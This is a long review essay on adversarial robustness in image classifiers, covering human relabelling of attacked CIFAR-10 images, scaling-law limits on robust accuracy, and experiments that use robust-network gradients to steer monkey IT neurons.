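Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 photographs and their nearest neighbours in other classes. The smallest distance was 0.212 (54 grey levels) within the training set and 0.220 (56 grey levels) between a test photograph and a training photograph. Two photographs of different classes could each move by the full attack budget of 8 grey levels and still be at least 38 grey levels apart. These measurements might seem to rule out class-changing attacks at that budget.

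They used this separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and an attack moves a photograph by less than r. The altered photograph is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the answer doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27 grey levels, more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods, because well-separated classes do not force a trade-off. They added that they measured only the collected photographs. Closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

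The theorem assumes that the original label remains correct everywhere within the budget, but nobody checked this by looking at images within that budget. The distance ε* is the distance to the nearest possible image that people would put in another class, and the dataset contains very few of those images, so a perturbed dog image can look like a cat without being close to any cat image in CIFAR-10.

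MNIST provides a counterexample. Its training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so a nearest-class classifier would withstand any change of up to about 0.37. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3, people gave new labels to between a fifth and a quarter of them, and the classifier would wrongly keep the old labels on those digits.

The ℓ∞ distance is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look, since two pictures of a dog that are identical except for one bright speck can be 54 grey levels apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to a photograph of another class than to any photograph of its own class.

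### The images that beat the best network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied the attacks that still succeed against robust networks. They trained a large convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of the test photographs correctly without an attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 73.71%, about three points above the previous record, which means it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack.

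Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 original photographs and their perturbed versions. They worked at their own pace, choosing one of the ten classes for each image and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater for the perturbed versions.

An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive and the other invalid images ambiguous.

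| What people saw | Images | Share of the 2,629 | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class (network error) | 1,902 | 72% | 19.0% |
| No clear class (ambiguous) | about 443 | 17% | 4.4% |
| The network's wrong class (class-changing) | about 284 | 11% | 2.8% |

By this count, about 28% of the residual attacks were ambiguous or class-changing, and 72% were network errors. The class-changing images are the most striking, showing birds and deer that do not appear in the originals, but they make up less than 3% of test images.

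Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the whole attacked test set. The three people were right about 1,675 of the 2,629 images on average, or 64%. Assuming that they would label all the other images correctly gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%$$

(They report 90.46%.) GPT-4 was right about only 44% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.3% on the same assumption.

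The assumption about the other 7,371 images matters. If people mislabelled just 2% of them, the estimate would fall to 89%.

Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not a human equivalent of robust accuracy. The attack searched for the worst image for the network, and people then saw the result. An attack aimed at people would presumably lower their accuracy further. It would be fairer to compare people with a second robust network, as in the nine-animal experiment.

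### How much did the attack cause?

The 2,629 failures in the robust accuracy figure include 632 test photographs that the network, at 93.68% accuracy, misclassifies before anyone changes them. It classified the other 1,997 correctly until the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues do not report how many of the 727 invalid images come from each group. If all of them came from the 1,997, the invalid share of that group would be 36%, compared with 28% of all failures, and it would be lower if any came from the 632.

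People also found some of the original images hard. At this resolution, a distant bird may occupy only a handful of pixels. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. They therefore mislabelled about 11% of the clean images if the 25% means percentage points, or about 15% if it is a relative drop. Either way, roughly a third of their mistakes on the perturbed images would have occurred without the attack. The attack therefore accounts for about 6 of the 9.5 points by which the human estimate falls short of 100%.

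Applying the validity rule to the clean photographs would show how many were invalid before the attack. The three people have already labeled them, so this would take almost no extra work.

The rule also has a weakness that hides ambiguity. Imagine an image that looks equally like a horse and a dog, so that each of the four raters has an even chance of giving the original label. The chance that at least two of them give it is

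$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 - 4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{11}{16} \approx 69\%$$

and a single confident answer would also be enough. Most evenly divided images would therefore count as valid. For an image in which nobody can see anything, and everyone guesses among ten classes, the chance is only about 5% if no correct guess is confident. The rule is good at catching images that show nothing recognizable but poor at catching those that could be either of two things. Some of the 1,902 "network errors" are probably ambiguous images of the second kind.

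Including GPT-4 as a rater can only have reduced the number of invalid images, because an extra rater can add a second correct answer but can't remove one.

For the deceptive images, the agreement between people and the network is stronger evidence than the error rate. If all three people were wrong about an image and chose at random among the nine wrong classes, at least two would pick the network's class only about 3% of the time, far below the observed 39%. But human mistakes aren't random. Anyone who misclassifies a blurry cat will probably choose "dog", and so will the network. If each person had a 43% chance of choosing the network's class when wrong, coincidence would produce the observed figure. That chance may be too high for ordinary confusions across all ten classes, but it is conceivable for cats and dogs or for deer and horses. The examples that Bartoldson and colleagues print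 include a cat that became a bird and a bird that became a deer, which are harder to explain this way.

The raters are the other weak point. There were only three, they belonged to the team running the study, and they knew they were looking at attacked images. The web page they used kept a running score of how often they agreed with the network. Someone who expects a trick may reject the obvious answer, or may look harder and recover the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters. They have put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where visitors label each perturbed image before its original.

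### A ceiling near 90%?

The human estimate was an attempt to explain a prediction that robust accuracy would level off. Bartoldson and colleagues had trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of the formulas reduces to

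$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Doubling the size of the network shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the data shrinks the second by about the same. No amount of either reduces the last term. To turn a loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

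With L = 0.48, this gives 89.8%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network needed. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

The 89.8% limit is close to the human estimate of 90.5%, but it is uncertain. A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to more of the data, has a last term of 0.52, which the same line converts to a limit of 87%. With images from the generators they actually had, the limit is about 84%. The best network they trained reached 74%, so all these limits are well beyond the results used to fit the line. The predictions also assume a simpler attack than AutoAttack, which usually gives an accuracy about one point lower.

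The constant last term doesn't necessarily represent images that nobody could classify, either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained only networks from the WideResNet family, all with much the same method, so the term would also include errors from anything that family and method cannot learn. They say the scaling results need testing on other designs and datasets.

The human estimate also depends on which network was attacked. AutoAttack would fool a standard network on nearly every test image, but the perturbations would barely affect people, so their estimated accuracy would be close to their accuracy on clean photographs. The estimate falls only when the network is robust enough for attacks on it to change what people see, whereas the formula's limit is a single number for all networks of the family. The two figures could therefore agree near 90% for a 2024 network and differ for a better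 one.

Training attacks may contribute to the limit too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a mixture of horse and dog after the weaker, ten-step attack used in training, yet the network is still trained to label it "horse". The work is preliminary, and they don't say how common such images are.

### If robust accuracy keeps rising

A better network would make fewer plain errors, so invalid images would make up a larger share of the attacks that still succeeded. If the same 727 images stayed invalid and still fooled every network, the shares would be as follows.

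| Robust accuracy | Images that defeat the network | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| 73.7% | 2,629 | 28% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 36% |
| 85% | 1,500 | 48% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 73% |
| 92.7% | 727 | 100% |

On these figures, most residual attacks would still be plain network errors at 85%, but by 90% most would be ambiguous or class-changing. The claim that residual attacks are genuine ambiguities may therefore hold only for networks much better than today's.

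Robust accuracy has not moved towards that point since 2024. RobustBench still ranked the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first in April 2026, at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified version of the network scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack designed to get around the modification lowers this to 73.10%. Two years without a new record are equally compatible with a ceiling, with the enormous amount of compute that the scaling law predicts further progress would need, and with researchers moving on to other problems.

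There is little reason to expect the invalid set to stay the same, though. AutoAttack searches for images that a particular network gets wrong, so a different network would yield different images. It also doesn't check how people would classify them. For a photograph of a horse, it might return an image that everyone calls a dog, even though the budget also contains one that everyone calls a horse and the network calls a dog. The study would then count the photograph as invalid despite the network's clear error. An attack that looked for such errors would shrink the invalid set.

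The set could also grow. A network that classified every image as people do, including perturbed images, would fail on every photograph that has a class-changing image within the budget, provided the attack found it. Nobody has counted these photographs. Some could be among the 7,371 that the current network classified correctly, because it may have kept the label "horse" for an image that people would call a dog, as the MNIST networks did with altered digits. The robust accuracy of a perfectly human-like network could therefore be well below 90%.

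### Removing images from the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the CIFAR-10 test. Their network would then score 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.5%, and the human estimate would rise to 96.5%. The gap between the network and people would hardly change, going from 16.8 points to 17.0, and would still account for most of the network's errors.

A fixed list of exclusions would be a poor basis for comparing networks. It comes from attacks on one network and contains only images that this network got wrong, so applying it can only raise that network's score. It leaves in images that count as correct because the network gave them the original label, even though people would not. A fair score would require raters to label a sample of both successful and failed attacks, separately for each network. Reporting the three outcomes separately would also help distinguish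 a network whose attacks produce convincing cats from one whose attacks produce faint noise.

The other proposal is to change the attack so that it generates only images that keep their original label. A smaller perturbation budget would exclude some images whose class has changed, but also many that the network plainly gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues give an example of two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that nobody notices. Both changes have the same ℓ2 length, so any limit on length that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

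They also prove that a perfect limit would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some measure of distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One could then classify any new picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. An automatic check on whether an attack has preserved the class must therefore make mistakes, at least until some network classifies images as people do, so for now people have to look at the images.

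### Relabelling since 2024

Few studies have asked people what they see in attacks of the usual size. Fort describes two attacks on the multi-scale network, both within 8/255. One aimed to change a house into a road, and the other a sea into a mountain. He showed the attacked images at a lecture with a short list of possible classes, and the audience consistently chose the target class. This suggests that such small changes can mislead people, but two selected images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens.

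Other recent experiments address different questions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered by geometric patterns that defeat some networks, and their average accuracy stayed above 93%. But those patterns are overlays rather than small changes to each pixel. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used changes of 1 to 8 grey levels on photographs of birds, but asked people only whether an image had been altered, and someone can notice an alteration while still seeing the same bird.

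In the largest of the recent experiments, Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks disagree about pictures because the pictures are ambiguous. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with ten judgements per picture. If the pictures were ambiguous, people should have been divided too, but the majority answer of the other viewers predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

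The four networks used to make the pictures predicted people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the two in each pair always give opposite answers. Whenever one agrees with a viewer, the other does not, so the average has to be 50%. The fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people on 67% of trials, while people agreed with one another on 81%. The result shows that pictures can confuse robust networks while remaining fairly clear to people. However, we can't use it to estimate what share of residual attacks are invalid, because the pictures came from a generator and not from small changes to photographs.

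A small experiment could measure that share properly. It could take a random sample of 500 photographs that the robust network classifies correctly before AutoAttack perturbs them but not after, and prepare three versions of each: one with the attack on the robust network, one with an attack of the same size on a standard network, and one with random noise of the same size. People who didn't know which version they were seeing would choose one of the ten classes or answer "I can't tell". If noise caused as many mistakes as the attack on the robust network, the mistakes would be due to the pictures being tiny and degraded. If only the attack on the robust network drew people towards a particular wrong class, the perturbation would have to be adding features of that class.

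If ten people labeled each version, the experiment would need 15,000 labels, slightly fewer than the 15,774 the three raters gave in 2024. Ten answers per image would reveal the even splits that the 2024 rule tended to miss. If the true invalid share were 28%, a sample of 500 would estimate it with a standard error of about two percentage points. A further sample from the 7,371 images that the network got right would test the assumption behind the human estimate.

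## Do monkey neurons respond to small image changes as robust networks predict?

Labels are a coarse measure of how an image change affects a viewer, since someone who answers "dog" both before and after the change may still have processed the two images differently. Electrodes in a monkey's brain measure the effect more finely, because firing can rise or fall by any amount and the animal doesn't have to choose an answer. Most of the recordings come from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognizing objects.

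As in the experiments on people, researchers use a network's gradient to design image changes. They fit the network to a monkey's recorded responses, compute a change that should raise or lower a particular response, and show the monkey the changed image. This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because researchers use the network itself to generate the images that could prove it wrong.

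### Fitting a network to a brain

An electrode in IT usually picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers refer to recording sites rather than single neurons. The monkey looks at a dot while photographs appear for about a tenth of a second each. For each photograph, the researchers count the spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appears.

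They then feed the same photographs to a network already trained on ImageNet and take the activations φ(x) of one of its layers. A linear readout converts these into a predicted response for site i:

$$\hat r_i(x) = w_i \cdot \varphi(x) + b_i$$

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match the recorded spike counts. The layer and the readout together form an encoding model. Every step from the pixels to the predicted response is differentiable, so the model has an input gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the site fire more. PGD works as it does in an attack on a classifier, but uses the predicted response in place of the loss. In the next recording session, the monkey sees the original and changed images in random order.

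### How far can a small change move one site?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used this procedure to compare 21 IT sites with the units of artificial networks. They define the sensitivity of site i as the largest change in its response r that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

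$$s_i(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|\, r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta) \,\big|$$

They average this over images and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered photographs:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_i(x,\varepsilon)\big]}{\sigma_i}$$

If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the worst perturbations change its response by an average of 30 spikes per second, its normalized sensitivity is 30/40, or 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparison between sites, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, and network units, whose outputs have an arbitrary scale.

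They chose the network by three tests: how closely a layer's overall pattern of activity resembled that of IT, how well the layer predicted IT responses, and how strongly perturbations aimed at the layer affected IT sites without any fitting. The same late layer of a ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, scored best on all three. The perturbation test separated the candidates most clearly.

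The experiment then ran for six days, and each day the monkey saw a new batch of photographs along with versions perturbed for each site. The researchers then refitted the whole model, not just the readout, to the new responses. If a perturbation didn't raise a site's firing as predicted, the refitting could correct for that before the next batch was made. This is a form of adversarial training that uses the monkey's neural responses as the correct answers. Between the second and sixth days, the shift produced by perturbations of length 1 grew 2.7-fold.

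Within the small budgets tested, the perturbations changed the responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their ordinary variation across photographs. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than these units, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is much more robust than a standard network. But units in two robust networks, both trained with a budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

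The sites responded to very small changes. An ℓ2 change of 1 is smaller than changing a single pixel from black to white, which has a length of √3, or about 1.7. When people saw an original image and a version perturbed by this amount in quick succession, they could tell whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 97% of the time when the two images were obviously different. At the same ℓ2 length, random noise and blends with other photographs changed the sites' responses far less, which helps explain why earlier researchers thought IT was insensitive to such small changes.

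The effect wasn't due to a few unusual sites, either. At every site, sensitivity rose significantly as the budget grew from 1 to 10.

### Why the IT figure is a minimum

Sensitivity is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget. For a network unit, Guo and colleagues could search for this perturbation with exact gradients, and they kept the one with the largest effect from 100 searches with different random starts. For an IT site, they had to search using an imperfect model. Any error in the model makes the site look more robust than it is.

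Their averaging also underestimates the effect of perturbations. They counted a shift as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted and as negative if it went the other way. If every perturbation truly changes a site's firing rate by 10 spikes per second, but the model gets the direction right only 80% of the time, the estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 spikes per second. Averaging absolute differences would have made a useless perturbation seem effective, because spike counts vary even when the same image appears twice.

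Better perturbations could therefore only widen the gap in sensitivity between IT sites and robust units. Guo and colleagues conclude that individual units in robust networks are already at least as robust as IT sites. But the data don't put an upper limit on the sites' sensitivity, so they don't show that the sites and units are nearly equal in robustness.

This limitation matters more because the network was adversarially trained. If IT sites respond to some of the changes it was trained to ignore, a search with this network would probably miss them. The refitting could correct only the omissions that the monkey's responses happened to reveal. Two systems can also be equally sensitive overall without being sensitive to the same changes. The better evidence that the network resembles IT is that its perturbations worked on real sites, and worked much better than noise.

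### Beyond the preferred category

Many IT sites respond more to some categories of object than to others, and neuroscientists have long used these preferences to describe what a site does. To test how stable the preferences are, Guo and colleagues found the categories of ImageNet photograph that excited each site most and least. They then perturbed images from the least exciting category, which for one site was dogs, to make the site fire more.

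The perturbed images evoked as strong a response as the preferred category usually did at an average budget of 4.0, and at 2.5 for the site with the dogs. At a budget of 10, they drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. Yet the images didn't usually look like members of the preferred category.

IT contains roughly ten million neurons, and recognition presumably depends on the pattern of activity across many of them, so one site's firing need not match what the animal sees. A perturbation designed for one site doesn't constrain how the others respond, and they may still respond as they would to any dog. If a later brain area averaged the firing of 100 sites, a change at one of them would shift the average by only a hundredth as much.

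People's answers also suggest that a perturbation can change a neural site's response without changing what is perceived. In the nine-animal experiment, targeted perturbations with a budget below 9 rarely led people to choose the target animal. In the monkey experiment, a budget of 9 was enough for perturbations to make a site respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how vision can seem so robust when individual IT sites are so sensitive to small image changes. Recognition may be less robust than people think, or some mechanism may correct errors across the IT population or in a later area. Averaging over many sites would be a simple mechanism, but it would protect only against attacks on single sites. An attack on the whole population could shift every site slightly in the same direction, as the adversary did to the weak features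 in the toy problem.

### Steering several sites together

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) tried to control several sites at once. The goal might be to make one site fire more while the other nine respond as they would to the original photograph, or to increase firing at three sites by equal amounts without changing the rest.

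Before analysing the responses, they rescaled them so that, across ordinary photographs, each coordinate had a standard deviation of 1 and no two were correlated. On this scale, 4σ covers roughly the whole range of a site's normal responses. If Δ is the change that a perturbation causes in the responses of n sites, and û is the intended direction with length 1, the wanted and unwanted effects are

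$$\text{wanted} = \Delta\cdot\hat u, \qquad \text{unwanted} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The search maximized the wanted effect while keeping the predicted unwanted effect below a limit between 0.1σ and 0.5σ. This limit applies to the neural response, not to the pixels. The researchers describe the image changes as nearly imperceptible, but this was their own visual impression, not the result of a viewer test.

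Each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs twice each. Overnight, the researchers fitted a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 2, the same kind of robust network as in the 2022 study, and used it to perturb new photographs. On the second day, they recorded the responses to the originals and the perturbed versions, typically about 40 times each. They ran six of these experiments, using three monkeys.

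One experiment targeted single sites in a group of seven. For three of them, the average response to 50 photographs rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other sites changed little. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second reached an average of 514. Another reached 152, near the top of its normal range of 27 to 164.

Four experiments tested directions that involved several of ten sites. The average shift along the chosen direction was 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the unwanted effect. This ratio makes the control look more precise than it was, because the unwanted effect is defined as the total sideways shift divided by √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten sites. The total sideways shift was about 3.1σ, slightly more than the intended shift. The response to a typical image therefore moved at about 50° to the intended direction, compared with an average of 90° for a random shift.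 The sideways shifts differed from image to image and partly cancelled out, so the shift averaged over images was closer to 30° from the intended direction.

The model overestimated the intended shifts and underestimated the unwanted effect. In simulations, it predicted average shifts of roughly 4σ to 10σ, depending on the direction, and an unwanted effect at most half as large as the monkeys showed. It generally predicted correctly which directions would be easier. The average of 2.7σ is probably higher than randomly chosen directions would give, because in three of the four experiments the researchers chose eight of the ten directions for being the easiest according to the model.

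They suggest several reasons for the errors. Monkeys' brains may differ from one another in ways that no single network can capture, the network may be a poor model of any monkey, or the fitted readout may be inaccurate. To test the last explanation, they replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so the network was the right model by construction. Even with as many fitting images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of wanted to unwanted effects was five times lower than predicted. Fitting errors alone could therefore explain much of the shortfall, so it isn't strong evidence that robust networks are wrong about IT.

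The last experiment came closer to ordinary viewing by showing the monkeys eight cropped parts of a scene in quick succession, to mimic eye movements. The researchers chose 11 directions in a group of six sites so that the changes in firing, drawn as a grid, would spell "MIT". The letters were legible in the recordings. The average shift was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for isolated photographs.

This work and the six-day experiment show that a robust network can steer IT sites, but neither repeated the procedure with a standard network, so they don't show that a standard one would do worse.

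### Does the network have to be robust?

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face patches, areas of IT that respond strongly to faces, in two macaques. For each recording site, they fitted two encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs, one using a standard ResNet-50 and the other an adversarially trained version. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

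The researchers then picked the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site and each model, they altered each of ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version that should lower the site's firing to one that should raise it. The next day they showed the monkey these images and calculated the correlation between the intended level and the actual firing.

| Average correlation over five sites | Robust network | Standard network |
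|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The gap is about the same in both monkeys. If the sites are independent, the gap is roughly four times its standard error in the second monkey and more than that in the first. The standard network also had some control over neural responses, since its correlations are well above zero.

The researchers also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This comparison is useful because it tests both models on the same images, whereas the main test evaluates each model separately.

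A correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a model predicted a rise of 50 spikes per second and the site's firing rose steadily by 5, the correlation could still be perfect. The robust network may therefore overestimate the effects of the image changes here too. With only two networks and ten sites, all in face patches, we can't tell how far the advantage extends to other networks or sites.

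The images suggest what the difference might be. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), an earlier abstract by the same team, reports that the robust network mainly strengthened connected outlines, such as face-like curves, while the standard one mainly changed textures into something like fur. These are the researchers' own descriptions, but they match what people see in the gradients of robust and standard networks.

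Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, has since extended the comparison to ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from anterior IT and from V3 and V4, two earlier stages of the visual pathway. Most of the networks other than AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The transformer result suggests that the advantage isn't limited to ResNet-50. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues as further evidence that robust networks give stronger control.

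Simulations raise the same concern about standard networks. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted encoding models to brain scans of four people, in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Models based on 14 networks without adversarial training predicted the scans about equally well. But an image change with an ℓ2 length of 5, too small for people to notice, could push a model's prediction for the face area to an extreme value, while shuffled noise of the same size did almost nothing. Predictions from models based on robust networks changed much less. Perturbations designed for one standard model also tended not to work on others, while those designed for robust models transferred better.

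Nobody scanned people while they looked at these perturbed images, so the study can't show which models are right. Its argument against the standard models assumes that the brain's response shouldn't change when people can't see a difference. The IT recordings count against that assumption, because sites responded to changes of length 1 that people detected no better than chance. The scanned response might still be steady, because a brain scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does. The standard models' disagreement with one another is stronger evidence against them, since at most one of several conflicting predictions can be correct.

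### Why a good predictor can be a poor guide

Two models can make nearly the same predictions for photographs and still produce very different image changes. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain this with linear regression. A prediction depends on w · x, the dot product of the fitted weights and an image's features. Control moves the features along w. If a feature barely varies across photographs, a large error in its weight barely affects the predictions but can dominate the direction of w.

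Suppose there are only two features, a coarse shape x₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and a fine texture x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.05, which vary independently. A neuron responds to the shape alone, but the fitted model has a wrong weight for the texture:

$$r = x_1, \qquad \hat r = x_1 + 3x_2$$

Across photographs, the texture term has a standard deviation of only 0.15, so the prediction and the neuron's response have a correlation of

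$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.15^2}} \approx 0.99$$

If the image's features move by a distance of 1 in the direction that raises the model's prediction fastest, (1, 3)/√10, the model predicts a rise of √10, or about 3.2. The neuron's response actually rises by 1/√10, or about 0.32, because most of the movement is in texture. With the correct weights, a move of the same distance would have produced a rise of 1. So a model with a correlation of 0.99 on photographs produces less than a third of the possible rise, and predicts ten times the rise that occurs. The move also shifts texture by 19 of its standard deviations, far beyond anything in a photograph.

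This matches three findings that Wang, Prince and colleagues report from the larger set of recordings. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well were often bad at designing images to control them. The networks that failed at control tended to add fine, rapidly varying patterns that had little effect on the neurons. Some networks that couldn't design effective images could still predict which of another network's images would work. In the example, the faulty model can correctly predict the response to an image that changes only the shape, because the wrong weight doesn't affect that prediction.

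The theory covers regression in general, but it suggests why robust networks might do better. If adversarial training reduces off-manifold sensitivity, as Srinivas and colleagues found, the regression has fewer off-manifold features to wrongly rely on. The same change may therefore make the network's gradients both easier for people to interpret and more effective at changing neurons' responses.

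The theory also implies that the amount of data matters, because with enough recordings the regression would find the right weight even for a feature that hardly varies. Prince and colleagues used 800 photographs to fit each model, while the 2025 experiments on groups of sites used more than 10,000. More data might remove some of the standard network's disadvantage. If it did, the robust network would still need fewer recordings to give good control, which is useful in practice but weaker evidence that its features match those in IT.

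### Images that changed both neurons and people's answers

Changes in firing matter more for vision if they accompany changes in what people report. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed the same altered images to monkeys and people. They tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces look like human faces, and noise patterns look like human faces. The changes were large and visible, with a root-mean-square size of 14 to 28 grey levels. The upper end corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 43 on a 224×224-pixel image.

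One of their methods resembles the later experiments. They fitted a ResNet-101 that had not been adversarially trained to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey's face patches. They then altered images so that the predicted responses matched the pattern that real monkey faces produce. For comparison, they blended each image with a face from the target category, used CycleGAN (a network that translates pictures from one category into another), and made ordinary adversarial examples that fooled 14 networks together.

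The researchers trained a classifier on the monkeys' neural responses to unaltered faces, then used it to judge whether the neurons responded to an image as they would to a monkey face. The classifier was 98% accurate on new unaltered faces. People chose directly between two categories and had at least a second to look at each image.

Turning human faces into monkey faces was the hardest task. At the largest budget, the classifier labeled 21% of the CycleGAN images and 19% of the images from the neuron-fitted network as monkeys, compared with 16% for blends aligned with the original face. The neural evidence here is weak, because flipping the CycleGAN changes upside down also gave 16%. People, however, called 64% of the images from the neuron-fitted network monkey faces, significantly more than for the blends.

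Noise was easier to turn into a face. Simple blends succeeded with more than 90% of images for both neurons and people. For neurons, the most effective control, blurring, succeeded with only 16%. The neural results for turning monkey faces into human ones are hard to interpret because merely degrading the pictures often had the same effect on the classifier.

Images that affected the neurons more also tended to affect people more. The correlation across images was modest, at least 0.24 in each of the three tasks, but about as high as the variation between individuals allowed. This supports using monkey recordings to study human vision, at least for faces, but doesn't establish that the changes in these neurons cause the change in what people see.

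The ordinary adversarial examples had almost no effect on either species, although the 14 networks included the ResNet-101 that the researchers later fitted to neurons. So the same standard network could guide effective changes when they targeted recorded firing patterns, but not when it contributed to an attack on class labels. Robustness therefore isn't the only way to get perturbations that work on people. However, the standard network in the nine-animal experiment had a harder task, since people had more labels to choose from. We can't tell from these two results how much fitting to neurons can make up for a lack of robustness.

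Yuan and colleagues also found that the mean squared change needed to fool people half the time was more than 100 times larger than the change needed to fool networks. In ℓ2 distance, which grows with the square root of the mean squared change, the factor was about 11 for turning monkey faces into human ones and about 19 for the reverse. They caution that the true factor is probably smaller, because attacking a network is much easier than attacking a brain.

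Their encoding models also predicted responses to altered images poorly when fitted only to unaltered ones. The models did about as badly when fitted to one category of ordinary picture and tested on another, so the problem was not specific to altered images. It persisted across eight networks and several fitting methods.

None of these studies used both robust and standard networks on both monkeys and people. One could fit a network of each kind to the same neural recording sites, use each to design image changes of the same ℓ2 length, and show all the images to both species. If the robust network's images were better at changing the neurons' responses but no better at changing people's answers, its advantage would be in predicting individual sites, not what viewers see.

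## Do robust networks predict brain recordings and human choices on benchmark images better?

In the monkey experiments, robust networks were better than standard ones at designing images that changed the firing of neurons, but those experiments tested each network mainly on images it had helped design. A benchmark uses a fixed set of images, chosen without regard to any particular network, and responses already recorded from monkeys or people. On benchmarks, the advantage of robust networks is much less consistent. They predict the responses of neurons at an early stage of the visual pathway better than standard networks do, but they are not clearly better at predicting human brain scans or people's answers.

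### How a benchmark scores a network

Brain-Score is a software library that scores networks against a large collection of recordings and behavioural experiments. Its neural benchmarks cover four stages of the visual pathway: V1 (the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex), V2, V4 and IT. Many of them use encoding models like those in the monkey experiments. The score is the correlation between the recorded responses and the readout's predictions for images not used for fitting.

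A neuron doesn't fire identically each time the same image appears, so even a perfect network couldn't reach a correlation of 1. The usual correction divides by the square root of the neuron's reliability, which measures how well its responses agree across repeated showings:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat r, r)}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

When reliability is 0.43, a perfect network would reach a correlation of about 0.65, so a measured correlation of 0.40 becomes a corrected score of 0.61.

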